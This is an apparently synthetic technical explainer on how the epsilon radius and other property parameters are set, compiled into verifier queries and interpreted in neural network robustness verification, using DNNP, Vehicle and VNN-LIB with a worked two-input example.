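# Parameterised correctness properties for neural networks: how epsilon and other property parameters are set, searched and interpreted

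## Properties, parameters and verdicts

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove how a trained network behaves on every input in some region. For example, a proof can show that no image close to a given photograph fools a classifier. Testing can't show this because it runs the network on one input at a time, and there are far too many such images to run. *Reluplex* (2017), an early landmark, described a solver of that name and applied it to networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

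Before a tool can prove anything about images "close to" a photograph, somebody has to choose a maximum distance, usually called epsilon (ε). This number is part of the requirement, and neither training nor the network determines it. A requirement that holds at one value of ε can fail at a slightly larger one, so saying that a network is robust means little without a value for ε.

### Networks and properties

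For verification, a network is a function N that maps a list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, to another list of numbers. In a classifier, each output is the score of one class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Between input and output, each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, most often ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Training sets the weights and constants, which don't change afterwards, so N is then a fixed function.

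A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden values:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

The score for class A is h1 and the score for class B is h2. The weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. At the reference input (1, 0.5), the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the network predicts class A with a margin of 1.

A property is a statement about N that covers many inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form: for every input x, if x meets condition P, then N(x) meets condition Q. One of its examples comes from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system on which Reluplex was first tried. If another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Here P limits the distance, angles and speeds that make up the input, and Q limits the advice.

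Conditions like these often leave a number open, and that number is a property parameter. In machine learning, "parameter" normally means a trained weight. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, distinguish the two by writing θ for the trained parameters and noting that most studies treat ε as an experimental setting chosen in advance. Changing a weight produces a different network, while changing ε changes only the property being checked. The network and the property are usually stored in separate files, and there are dedicated specification languages for writing properties.

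### Local robustness and the critical radius

Local robustness is the property researchers study most. Given a reference input x0 and a radius ε, a network is locally robust at x0 if it gives every permitted x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε the same class as x0. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change, and the set of inputs within ε of x0 is the norm ball. Under the L-infinity norm, the most common choice, the size of a change is the largest change in any single coordinate, so every pixel of an image may change by up to ε at once. For the small network, this "ball" is a square centred on (1, 0.5) with sides of length 2ε. The word "permitted" excludes invalid inputs, such as images with pixels brighter than white, but the small network accepts any pair of numbers.

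Definitions differ on what "the same class" means. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, compare the network's label for x with its label for x0. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare it with the correct label. The definitions agree when the network classifies x0 correctly, but a network that misclassifies x0 can still count as robust under the first. Notation also varies. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, write δ for the input radius and ε for the limit on how far the scores may move, while Cordeiro and colleagues swap the two letters.

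Both versions depend on the sign of the smallest margin over the ball, where the margin is the score of the required class minus the highest score of any other class. The property holds if this smallest margin is positive.

For the small network, the smallest margin is exactly 2(0.5 − ε) for every ε up to 0.5. Over this range, x1 + x2 is at least 1.5 − 2ε, so it stays positive. If x1 − x2, the sum inside the other ReLU, is also positive, the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. The smallest x2 in the square is 0.5 − ε, which gives a margin of 2(0.5 − ε). If x1 − x2 is zero or negative, h2 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2, which is at least 1.5 − 2ε and therefore larger than 2(0.5 − ε) = 1 − 2ε.

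It reaches zero at ε = 0.5, which is the critical radius, ε*. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines ε* as the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of the radii at which a violating input exists. The property holds below ε* and fails above it. There is only one such boundary because a larger ball contains every smaller one. At exactly 0.5, the input (1, 0) scores 1 for both classes. Ren and colleagues require a strictly positive margin, so they count this tie as a violation. If ties were allowed, the property would hold at 0.5 and fail just above it, but the critical radius would still be 0.5.

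No formula gives ε* for real networks, but checking robustness at a few radii can bracket it. At one input to an ACAS Xu network, the experiments in *Reluplex* found violations at radii of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 and proved robustness at 0.025 and 0.01, so ε* lies between 0.025 and 0.05 at that input. At another input to the same network, robustness held at 0.1.

### Queries and verdicts

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove a property for every input in a region or to find a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks it. A query is a specific question for the verifier, with the network and every property parameter fixed. For example, "Is the small network locally robust at (1, 0.5) for ε = 0.4 in the L-infinity norm?" is a query, but it would not be one if it left out ε or the norm.

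Verifiers take the question in negated form. "Every x in the square gets class A" is false exactly when some x in the square does not, and a search for one such x is something a constraint solver can carry out. The query for ε = 0.4 then becomes a list of constraints:

0.6 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.4
0.1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.9
h2 ≥ h1

If some input meets every constraint in the query, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and that input is a counterexample. If no input does, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and the property holds. Newcomers tend to read these verdicts backwards because "satisfied" sounds like good news. It is also easy to forget to negate the property. A query with h1 > h2 as its last line returns SAT at once because the reference input itself meets it, and this result gives no information about robustness.

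Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the counterexample through the network, but an UNSAT answer covers infinitely many inputs, so accepting it mostly means trusting the tool. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules built around this difference. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one reporting a violation, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10. The organisers hope eventually to require checkable proofs for UNSAT answers. Rounding can also make a verdict unreliable. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that networks usually run in finite-precision arithmetic while solvers often treat them as functions on exact real numbers, so a verdict very close to the critical radius may not carry over to the running program.

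The third possible verdict is "unknown". A complete verifier returns it when time runs out, while an incomplete verifier can also return it because its method is too coarse to settle whether the property holds.

A complete verifier decides every query if it has enough time. This is possible for ReLU networks because each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, only linear constraints remain, and these are easy to solve. But with n ReLUs there can be 2^n combinations of states. Katz and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Small networks can still be manageable. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) reports that Marabou, a solver that accepts the same kind of query, always reached a conclusive answer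 on networks with a single layer of ten ReLUs, compared with the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network.

An incomplete verifier uses little compute to find a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the property holds, because the true margin is at least as large as the bound. If the bound is negative, the verifier returns "unknown", and running it for longer does not change the result.

### Interval bounds at three radii

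The simplest bound of this kind comes from interval bound propagation (IBP). *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that IBP is useful for training as well as checking. IBP replaces every value passing through the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. At a weighted sum, it computes the new centre from the old centres as usual, and the new half-width from the old half-widths using the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, it applies the function to each end of the interval.

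In the small network, x1 has centre 1 and x2 has centre 0.5, both with half-width ε. The sum x1 + x2 has centre 1.5 and the difference x1 − x2 has centre 0.5, both with half-width 2ε. So h1 is at least 1.5 − 2ε (for ε up to 0.75), h2 is at most 0.5 + 2ε, and the margin is at least 1 − 4ε. This lower bound is positive only when ε is below 0.25, which is half the critical radius.

The loss comes from x1, which must be 1 − ε to minimise h1 and 1 + ε to maximise h2. No single input does both, but interval arithmetic bounds the two sums separately and ignores that they share an input. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove the general version for networks without nonlinearities: the exact half-width comes from multiplying the weight matrices together and then taking absolute values, while IBP takes absolute values first.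 For the margin here, multiplying first gives (0, 2) and a half-width of 2ε, while taking absolute values first gives (2, 2) and 4ε. Both ReLUs stay on up to ε = 0.25, so the theorem describes this network exactly over that range.

Three test radii show what this does to the verdict.

| ε | Smallest margin | Interval bound | Verdict from intervals | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | holds | holds |
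| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | unknown | holds |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 | unknown | violated |

At 0.2 the cheap method is enough. It understates the margin by a factor of three, but the verdict needs only the sign.

At an epsilon of 0.4, the property is true, but interval bounds over the whole input square cannot prove it. A complete verifier would then use branch and bound, which splits an undecided query into smaller ones and bounds each of them. Ren and colleagues describe the standard split, on whether one ReLU is on or off. Here the second ReLU is the uncertain one, since x1 − x2 ranges from −0.3 to 1.3. If it is off, h2 is zero and the margin is at least 0.7. If it is on, the margin is 2·x2, which is at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, and together they cover the square, so the property holds. The second case needs a bounding method that tracks the cancellation of x1. *Scaling Neural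 Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses the same weight matrix to illustrate one such method, CROWN, which carries linear expressions in the original inputs through the network. CROWN recovers exact bounds in that example, while IBP gives an interval twice as wide. Plain intervals can also prove the property if the verifier splits the input region. Dividing the range of x1, from 0.6 to 1.4, into five strips of width 0.16 gives an interval lower bound on the margin of 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 in every strip.

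At 0.6 the property is false, because the input (1, −0.1) lies within the square and scores 0.9 for class A and 1.1 for class B. The interval bound is more negative than it was at 0.4, but the result is still "unknown" because a negative bound is not a counterexample.

An attack finds (1, −0.1) quickly by moving the input step by step in whatever direction shrinks the margin, which here means lowering x2 as far as the radius allows. At radius 0.4, the same attack stops at x2 = 0.1 with class A still ahead. No counterexample exists at that radius, but the attack's failure doesn't prove this. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight that survived an attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network classify the image as a "two".

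Many practical tools run an attack first and then attempt a proof. SuperSimple, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, used only these two steps, with incomplete bounds and no branching. On the main track it returned 1,007 SAT answers (counterexamples) and 544 UNSAT answers (proofs), against 1,182 and 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier. SuperSimple had results on 17 benchmarks and the winner on 24, which explains some of the gap, but not why it is so much wider for proofs. Counterexamples are often easy to find, and much of the computationally heavy machinery is used to prove that none exist.

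### From one input to a test set

Local robustness concerns a single input, so researchers assess a whole network by checking many test inputs at the same ε. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly, both unchanged and under every change up to ε. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. Bosman and colleagues note that some studies leave out inputs that the network misclassifies unchanged, which raises the percentage for the same network.

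Robust accuracy is a property of the network, but a verifier may not be able to establish it in full. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs for which a verifier has proved robustness, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If A is the right class for (1, 0.5), that input counts towards robust accuracy at 0.4, but a study relying on plain intervals would leave it out of certified accuracy. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, used a looser method if the solver failed, and counted the image as attackable if both failed.

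Enough inputs can go unresolved to leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for two image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, checked at ε = 2/255 with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The first had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of the images timing out. The second, a wider version of the same design, had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% timing out. If every image that timed out were robust, robust accuracy would be 72.62% for the first network and 74.61% for the second, so the wider network could be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

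## How a parameter is declared and given a value

A verifier takes one concrete query at a time. To avoid rewriting a property for every new radius, people write it once, with a name such as `epsilon` in place of the number, and supply the number when they run a tool. The tool substitutes the number and produces a list of constraints, like the one for the small network at ε = 0.4.

DNNP and Vehicle are specification languages that work this way, and each has a published example of local robustness. DNNP belongs to DNNV, a framework for running the same property file on different verifiers. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer describe support for 13 verifiers in *DNNV*. Vehicle compiles a specification into queries for a verifier. Daggitt (2026) explains in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* that Vehicle can also turn the specification into a training objective or export it to a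 proof assistant.

### Parameters in DNNP

A DNNP file is a Python file that ends in a logical formula. For the small network it could look like this:

```
import numpy as np
from dnnv.properties import *

N = Network("N")
centre = np.array([[1.0, 0.5]])
eps = Parameter("epsilon", float, default=0.1)

Forall(z, Implies(
    centre - eps < z < centre + eps,
    argmax(N(z)) == argmax(N(centre))))
```

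The formula requires every input z strictly inside the square around (1, 0.5) to have the same top-scoring class as the centre.

`Parameter` takes a name, a type and, optionally, a default value. The quoted name is the one that matters on the command line. DNNV's *Introduction to DNNP* has the same mismatch as the file above, with `eps` as the Python variable and "epsilon" in quotes, and the option that sets the value is `--prop.epsilon`. To check the small network at 0.4, a user would run:

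```
dnnv small.dnnp --network N small.onnx --marabou --prop.epsilon=0.4
```

The file `small.onnx` holds the trained network in ONNX, the usual format for exchanging networks between programs.

If the user leaves out `--prop.epsilon`, DNNV uses the default. This is convenient but can hide a mistake. If someone wants to check ε = 0.6 but forgets the option, DNNV checks the property at 0.1, where it holds, and returns UNSAT even though the property fails at 0.6. When a parameter has no default, the user has to supply a value at run time. Shriver and colleagues use both forms in one file for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The image index defaults to 1, and epsilon has no default.

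DNNV's README gives epsilon a default of 1.0 and shows how to replace it with `--prop.epsilon=2.0`. These values illustrate the syntax and are too large for most image classifiers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows almost any image to be changed into any other, and no useful classifier is robust to that.

Before DNNV calls a verifier, it computes everything in the file that doesn't depend on z. DNNV's *Networks* calls this concrete inference. The centre is a known input, so DNNV runs the network on it and replaces `argmax(N(centre))` with a class number. A sample run in DNNV's *Usage* shows the result for a digit classifier with 3,000 neurons. The printed property has a block of lower bounds that begins with −0.008, a block of upper bounds that begins with 0.008, and the requirement that the class be 9. The word "epsilon" doesn't appear, so a reader has to infer the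 radius. It was presumably 0.008, because the corner pixels of a handwritten digit are normally black, with value 0. The verifier, ERAN, returned UNSAT after 61 seconds.

DNNF, a companion tool, runs attacks on the same kind of file. According to DNNF's *Basic Usage*, it accepts the same option for property parameters, for example `--prop.epsilon=1`, and a separate option, `--set`, for attack settings such as the number of steps. Raising ε changes the property, whereas raising the number of steps from 20 to 40 only makes the attack more likely to find a counterexample if one exists.

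### Parameters in Vehicle

A Vehicle specification of the same property could look like this:

```
@network
score : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [2]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

@property
robust : Bool
robust = forall x .
  1 - epsilon <= x ! 0 <= 1 + epsilon and
  0.5 - epsilon <= x ! 1 <= 0.5 + epsilon =>
    score x ! 0 > score x ! 1
```

The labels `@network` and `@parameter` mark things that come from outside the file, and `x ! 0` is the first coordinate of x. The user supplies both on the command line:

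```
vehicle verify --specification small.vcl --network score:small.onnx \
  --parameter epsilon:0.4 --verifier Marabou
```

Vehicle's *Parameters* explains that one reason to use parameters is to reuse a specification with several values of epsilon. A parameter can be a truth value, an index, a natural number, an integer or a real number, and Vehicle fixes its value when it compiles the specification. The documentation describes no default like DNNP's, so the user has to give epsilon in the command.

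Vehicle's compiler can also infer the value of a parameter from the data if the parameter is declared with `@parameter(infer=True)`. Users can't set these parameters on the command line. An inferred parameter is typically the number of examples, n. If a specification declares n images and n labels, and both files contain 20 entries, the compiler sets n to 20. If the files have different lengths, compilation fails, which catches errors such as a missing row in the label file. Epsilon can't be inferred this way because nothing in the images or labels determines it.

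Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial chapter on handwritten digits, uses both kinds of parameter. It defines robustness around one image, then applies the definition to a whole dataset with the keyword `foreach`, which produces a list of truth values, one per image. The keyword `forall` would produce a single truth value for the dataset, so one fragile image among 500 would make the result false without showing that the other 499 passed.

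The tutorial's sample run uses `--parameter epsilon:0.005` on two images and verifies both, with nine queries per image, one for each digit the correct digit must outscore. Each query checks whether some input breaks that comparison. Any such input is a counterexample, so the image is robust only if all nine queries are UNSAT. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* explains that verifiers often can't handle "or" within a query, which is why one property can turn into many queries.

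### The two robustness specifications line by line

The DNNP example in the README and the specification in the Vehicle tutorial both express local robustness with a radius called `epsilon`, but they define different properties.

| Part of the specification | DNNV README | Vehicle tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Value of ε | 1.0 unless the user changes it | set on the command line |
| Change allowed in each pixel | less than ε | at most ε |
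| Valid pixel values | no check | 0 to 1 |
| Class to preserve | the network's prediction for the original image | the label in the dataset |
| Condition on the scores | same top-scoring class | label scores strictly higher than every other class |
| Output | one verdict for one image | one verdict per image |

Both specifications bound each pixel separately, which makes the norm L-infinity, although neither names it. Changing the norm therefore means rewriting the property. The tutorial sets this as an exercise for Euclidean distance, with a warning that Marabou, which works with linear arithmetic, can't handle every such definition.

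At exactly ε = 0.5, whether the small network satisfies the property depends on whether the bounds are strict. If they include the edge of the square, they permit the input (1, 0), where the tie violates the Vehicle condition. If they are strict, x2 is always above 0, so class A leads at every permitted input and the property holds.

This disagreement can occur only at the critical radius. Above it, some violating input lies at a distance smaller than ε, so strict bounds permit that input too. A radius of 0 can also be misleading, because strict bounds then permit no input, not even the original, and the property holds automatically for any network.

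Many solvers don't accept strict inequalities, so tools have to approximate them. DNNV's *Property Reduction* describes replacing "less than b" with "at most b′", where b′ is the largest representable number below b. In 32-bit arithmetic, with b = 1.5, b′ is about 1.49999988. Code for the Marabou verifier on the Frama-C server instead turns "greater than c" into "at least c + epsilon". This epsilon is a small numerical tolerance, not the perturbation radius. The altered constraint wrongly excludes values between c and c + epsilon.

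A range check can reverse the verdict at many more radii. Suppose the small network's inputs are sensor readings that always lie between 0.1 and 2. Without a range check, the property fails at ε = 0.6 because the specification allows the counterexample (1, −0.1). The check excludes this input and requires both readings to be at least 0.1, so class A leads by at least 0.2 and the property holds.

The languages don't force this choice. DNNV's *Examples* and README leave out the range check, but Shriver and colleagues include one in their Fashion-MNIST file. DNNV tests each counterexample by running the network on it. This confirms that the input breaks the property as written, but without a range check, the input may still be one that could never occur. The option `--save-violation` stores the counterexample so that a person can look at it.

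The choice of class matters when the network misclassifies the original input. Suppose the dataset labels (1, 0.5) as class B. At ε = 0.4, the DNNP property holds because the network predicts A throughout the square. The Vehicle property is violated at every radius, including 0, because the original input is itself a counterexample. Percentages for a whole test set therefore aren't comparable between the two versions.

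A DNNP user can switch to dataset labels, since a DNNP file can load any data that Python can. Switching from labels to the network's own predictions is harder in Vehicle, because a property that compares two predictions applies the network twice and, according to the tutorial, Marabou allows only one application per specification. DNNV avoids this by computing the original prediction before it builds the query.

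### VNN-LIB has no free parameters

Many verifiers read VNN-LIB, the format used in VNN-COMP, rather than DNNP or Vehicle. Version 1.0 is essentially a list of assertions about numbered inputs and outputs. It has no formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers ended up with incompatible variants of it. In December 2025, Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0, which has a formal grammar, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, along with software libraries that parse and check queries.

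Under the grammar that Roy and colleagues published in 2026, a query can't contain `epsilon` as a free parameter. A query contains a version number, at least one network declaration, and then any number of assertions. The network declarations introduce variables for inputs, outputs and, if needed, values inside the network. The assertions compare arithmetic expressions, which can contain only numbers and those variables. A query can't declare anything else, and the typing rules reject a variable that doesn't belong to a declared network.

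Adding an unused input to the network and calling it epsilon would not get around this, because the solver would then choose ε along with x. For the small network, with ε allowed to range from 0 to 0.6, the query would be SAT because violations exist at radii between 0.5 and 0.6. A query with ε fixed at 0.6 would give the same verdict.

A compiler therefore has to replace ε with a number. It also has to remove every other name that isn't a network variable. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, describe how Vehicle does this. The robustness tutorial is a simple case. Its `forall` ranges over perturbations p, and the network receives the image minus p. VNN-LIB has no variable for p, so the compiler solves for it in terms of the network's input. For the first coordinate of the small network, the steps at ε = 0.4 are:

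x1 = 1 − p1, so p1 = 1 − x1
−0.4 ≤ p1 ≤ 0.4 becomes −0.4 ≤ 1 − x1 ≤ 0.4
which gives 0.6 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.4

Daggitt and colleagues point out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can take on the order of n³ steps. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, n³ is about 480 million. The running time of their own algorithm grew only linearly with input size on the specifications they tested.

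The compiler also negates the `forall`, so that the query describes a counterexample. Written in VNN-LIB 2.0, the small network's query at ε = 0.4 is:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.4))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.9))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so `X[0]` is x1, `Y[0]` is the score of class A and `Y[1]` is the score of class B. The correct verdict is UNSAT. To check ε = 0.6, a script would change only the four bounds, to 0.4, 1.6, −0.1 and 1.1, and the correct verdict would then be SAT.

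The type `real` also affects what the verdict means. Roy and colleagues introduced it to explicitly allow solvers to ignore the rounding that occurs when the program runs. A query can instead use a type such as `float32`, which ties the verdict to 32-bit arithmetic. Version 1.0 could not express this distinction.

Neither ε nor the original input appears in the query. For the small network, a reader can recover both, since the midpoints of the bounds are 1 and 0.5 and each bound is 0.4 away from its midpoint. The same calculation can fail when a specification includes a range check. If a black pixel with value 0 may change by up to 0.4 but can't go below 0, its bounds are 0 and 0.4, and the calculation gives a radius of 0.2 instead of 0.4.

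Rescaling hides the original numbers even more. Daggitt's slides show a property of a controller that keeps a car on the road in a crosswind. The property limits two sensor readings to between −3.25 and 3.25 and requires a combination of the readings and the controller's output to stay strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. In the queries, the first range becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625, and the limit of 1.25 becomes 2.75 in one query and −5.25 in another. These numbers are correct, but a reader can't work out the original limits from them without knowing how the compiler rescaled the inputs.

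### Generating queries for many inputs and radii

Each query has fixed numbers, so every combination of input and radius needs its own query. A study of 100 digit images at 10 radii needs 1,000 queries, or 9,000 if each of the nine wrong digits gets a separate query. Scripts write the query files. The command `vehicle compile queries` saves them to a folder, in either Marabou's own format or VNN-LIB, with a plan for combining their results into a verdict on the original property. DNNV can also convert a DNNP property to VNN-LIB.

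These commands still take one value of ε at a time, so a study of several radii needs a loop around them. *VERification Of Neural Architectures (VERONA)*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, describes a Python package that runs experiments over many networks, images and values of ε from a single script. The package can pass the queries to several verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and nnenum, or run attacks instead. It can also spread the queries over a computing cluster, since each is independent of the others.

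VERONA's users must choose between one-to-any checks, which count a change to any other class as a violation, and one-to-one checks, which count only a change to one chosen class. If changes within ε can make the network classify an image of a 4 as a 9 but not as a 1, the one-to-any property is violated at that radius, while the one-to-one property with 1 as the target holds. The two checks are the same for the small network because it has only two classes.

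### What to record

To repeat a result, a reader needs to know epsilon's value, its unit and where the value was set. The unit matters because specifications often rescale pixels. Shriver and colleagues divide epsilon by 0.353, the standard deviation of the pixel values in Fashion-MNIST, so a user who enters 0.1 gets bounds about 0.28 away from the image in the network's own units. Their paper describes the Fashion-MNIST property as covering a distance of 1, but the specification file has no default for epsilon, so only the command they ran could confirm that number.

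Saved files may not contain the value either. Vehicle can store its queries and results in a cache, along with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the specification, each network and each dataset. The hashes can be used to tell whether any of these files has changed since the check, but the documentation doesn't list parameter values in the cache's index. The value of ε is built into the queries, but it can be hard to recover from them, as the small network shows, so it is easier to keep the full command.

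Languages and commands change between versions. An older edition of Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* uses `vehicle compile --target MarabouQueries`, while the current command is `vehicle compile queries --format MarabouQueries`. Older Vehicle specifications use the type `Rat`, for rational numbers, for numeric data, while current ones use `Real`. *DNNV* (Shriver, 2022) lists version 0.6.0, from August 2022, and the DNNV README requires a version of Python older than 3.10.

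Roy and colleagues say that a report should state the versions of both VNN-LIB and ONNX, which people sometimes omit. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query includes its own version number but, by design, not the name of the network file or the ONNX version. The solver receives the network separately, so the same query can run on a different network without any visible change.

For the small network, a sufficient record would look like this:

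| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Radius | 0.4, set on the command line; no default |
| Unit | the network's own input units, without rescaling |
| Norm and bounds | L-infinity, edge included |
| Valid inputs | any pair of numbers |
| Original input | (1, 0.5) |
| Class to preserve | A, which must score strictly higher than B |
| Network | `small.onnx`, with its hash and ONNX version |
| Query format | VNN-LIB 2.0, type `real` |
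| Software | names and versions of the compiler and verifier, with all options and the time limit |
| Verdict | UNSAT: the property holds |

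## What a value of epsilon means in input units

Epsilon has the same units as the inputs it bounds, so the meaning of ε = 1 depends on the input scale. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, in steps called grey levels. Postovan and Erașcu (2023) keep this scale for the traffic-sign classifiers in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*. With ε = 1, a pixel value may change by at most one grey level, and with ε = 10, a value of 24 may become any value from 14 to 34. Most image classifiers use values from 0 to 1, and on that scale ε = 1 covers the whole range from black to white.

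VNN-COMP 2026 includes benchmarks on both pixel scales, 0 to 255 and 0 to 1. Ladner and colleagues list the traffic-sign benchmark with radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 on the first scale, and a CIFAR-10 benchmark with a radius of 1/255 on the second. A radius of 1 on the first scale allows the same change to a pixel as a radius of 1/255 on the second.

### From grey levels to the network's inputs

Dividing grey levels by 255 puts them on the 0–1 scale, so a change of 8 levels becomes 8/255, or 0.0314. Many networks then expect normalised input. For each colour channel, the software subtracts the channel's mean m over the training images and divides by its standard deviation s. If x is the original value and x′ the changed one, the change after normalisation is

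(x′ − m)/s − (x − m)/s = (x′ − x)/s

Subtracting two normalised inputs cancels the mean but leaves the change divided by the standard deviation, s. When s is 0.247, a typical value for CIFAR-10, a change of 0.0314 becomes 0.127. The table shows the three scales for a channel with this standard deviation and a mean of 0.491.

| Scale | Valid values | 8 grey levels | ε = 1, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
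| Grey levels | 0 to 255 | 8 | 1 |
| Divided by 255 | 0 to 1 | 0.0314 | 255 |
| Normalised | −1.99 to 2.06 | 0.127 | 63 |

Each channel has its own standard deviation, so a single radius in grey levels becomes three slightly different radii after normalisation. In a channel with a standard deviation of 0.262, for example, a radius of 8 grey levels becomes 0.120.

A common mistake is to apply ε on the wrong side of the normalisation step. If someone means 8/255 on the 0–1 scale but adds and subtracts 0.0314 after normalisation, the box allows changes of only about 2 grey levels instead of 8. The verifier then checks a box with about a quarter of the intended radius, and its output doesn't reveal the error. The opposite mistake, using the normalised value 0.127 on the 0–1 scale, allows changes of about 32 grey levels and makes the network look more fragile than it is.

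Confusing raw and scaled units can reverse the verdict for the small network. Suppose its inputs are sensor readings divided by a standard deviation of 0.5, and the requirement is robustness to a change of 0.4 in the raw readings. In the network's units this is a change of 0.8, which is above the critical radius of 0.5, so the property is violated. A query with epsilon set to 0.4 returns UNSAT, which is correct for that query but establishes robustness only to raw changes of up to 0.2.

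Making normalisation the first layer of the network file avoids the problem, because the query can then use the 0–1 scale throughout. The same bounds mean different things for a file with this layer and a file without it, so a reader has to know which one the verifier received. Printing the bounds for one pixel and converting them back to grey levels by hand also helps.

When the inputs are different physical quantities, the same ε allows a different amount of change in each. DNNV's example for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks normalises five inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range. The ranges are 60,261 feet for the distance to the other aircraft, a full circle for each of two angles, and 1,100 and 1,200 feet per second for the two speeds. A radius of 0.05 on the normalised inputs would allow the distance to change by about 3,000 feet, each angle by 18 degrees, and the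 speeds by 55 and 60 feet per second. These proportions come from the normalisation ranges, and there is no reason to expect them to match the errors of real sensors.

DNNV's example avoids this by giving each input its own bounds in physical units and then normalising them. It requires the distance to be between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, which normalises to −0.3035 to −0.2986. Other benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 also use units suited to their inputs. An aircraft-maintenance benchmark changes sensor readings by 5% to 40%, and an indoor-robot benchmark moves the camera by distances such as 0.00001 metres or turns it by 0.00025 degrees.

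### L-infinity, L2, L1 and L0 radii

The norm matters as much as the unit. The table lists the four common norms and the size of the change (0.3, −0.4) in the small network's inputs under each. Its last two columns give the critical radius at the usual reference input, (1, 0.5), and at a second input, (−1, 2), where the network also predicts class A.

| Norm | Size of a change | Size of (0.3, −0.4) | ε* at (1, 0.5) | ε* at (−1, 2) |
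|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | largest change in any one number | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| L1 | sum of all the changes, ignoring signs | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| L0 | how many numbers change | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 0.5), the smallest change that breaks the property lowers x2 by 0.5 and leaves x1 alone. A change to a single input has the same size in the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms, so the critical radius is 0.5 in all three. At (−1, 2), class A loses its lead when x1 + x2 falls from 1 to 0, because both scores are then zero. Lowering both inputs by 0.5 does this, which gives a critical radius of 0.5 in L-infinity, 0.71 in L2 and 1 in L1. An L-infinity radius of 0.6 is therefore too large at this input, but an L2 radius of 0.6 is safe.

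This gap grows with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. If every number changes by 8/255, the L2 distance is

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

The corners of the L-infinity box with radius 8/255 are at an L2 distance of 1.74 from the image and an L1 distance of 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses an L2 radius of 0.141 for CIFAR-10. This is more than four times 8/255, but neither the L2 ball nor the L∞ box of radius 8/255 contains the other. Changing a single colour value by 36 grey levels keeps an image inside the ball but takes it outside the box, which limits each change to 8 levels. The box also includes images with all 3,072 values changed by 8 levels, which are far outside the ball.

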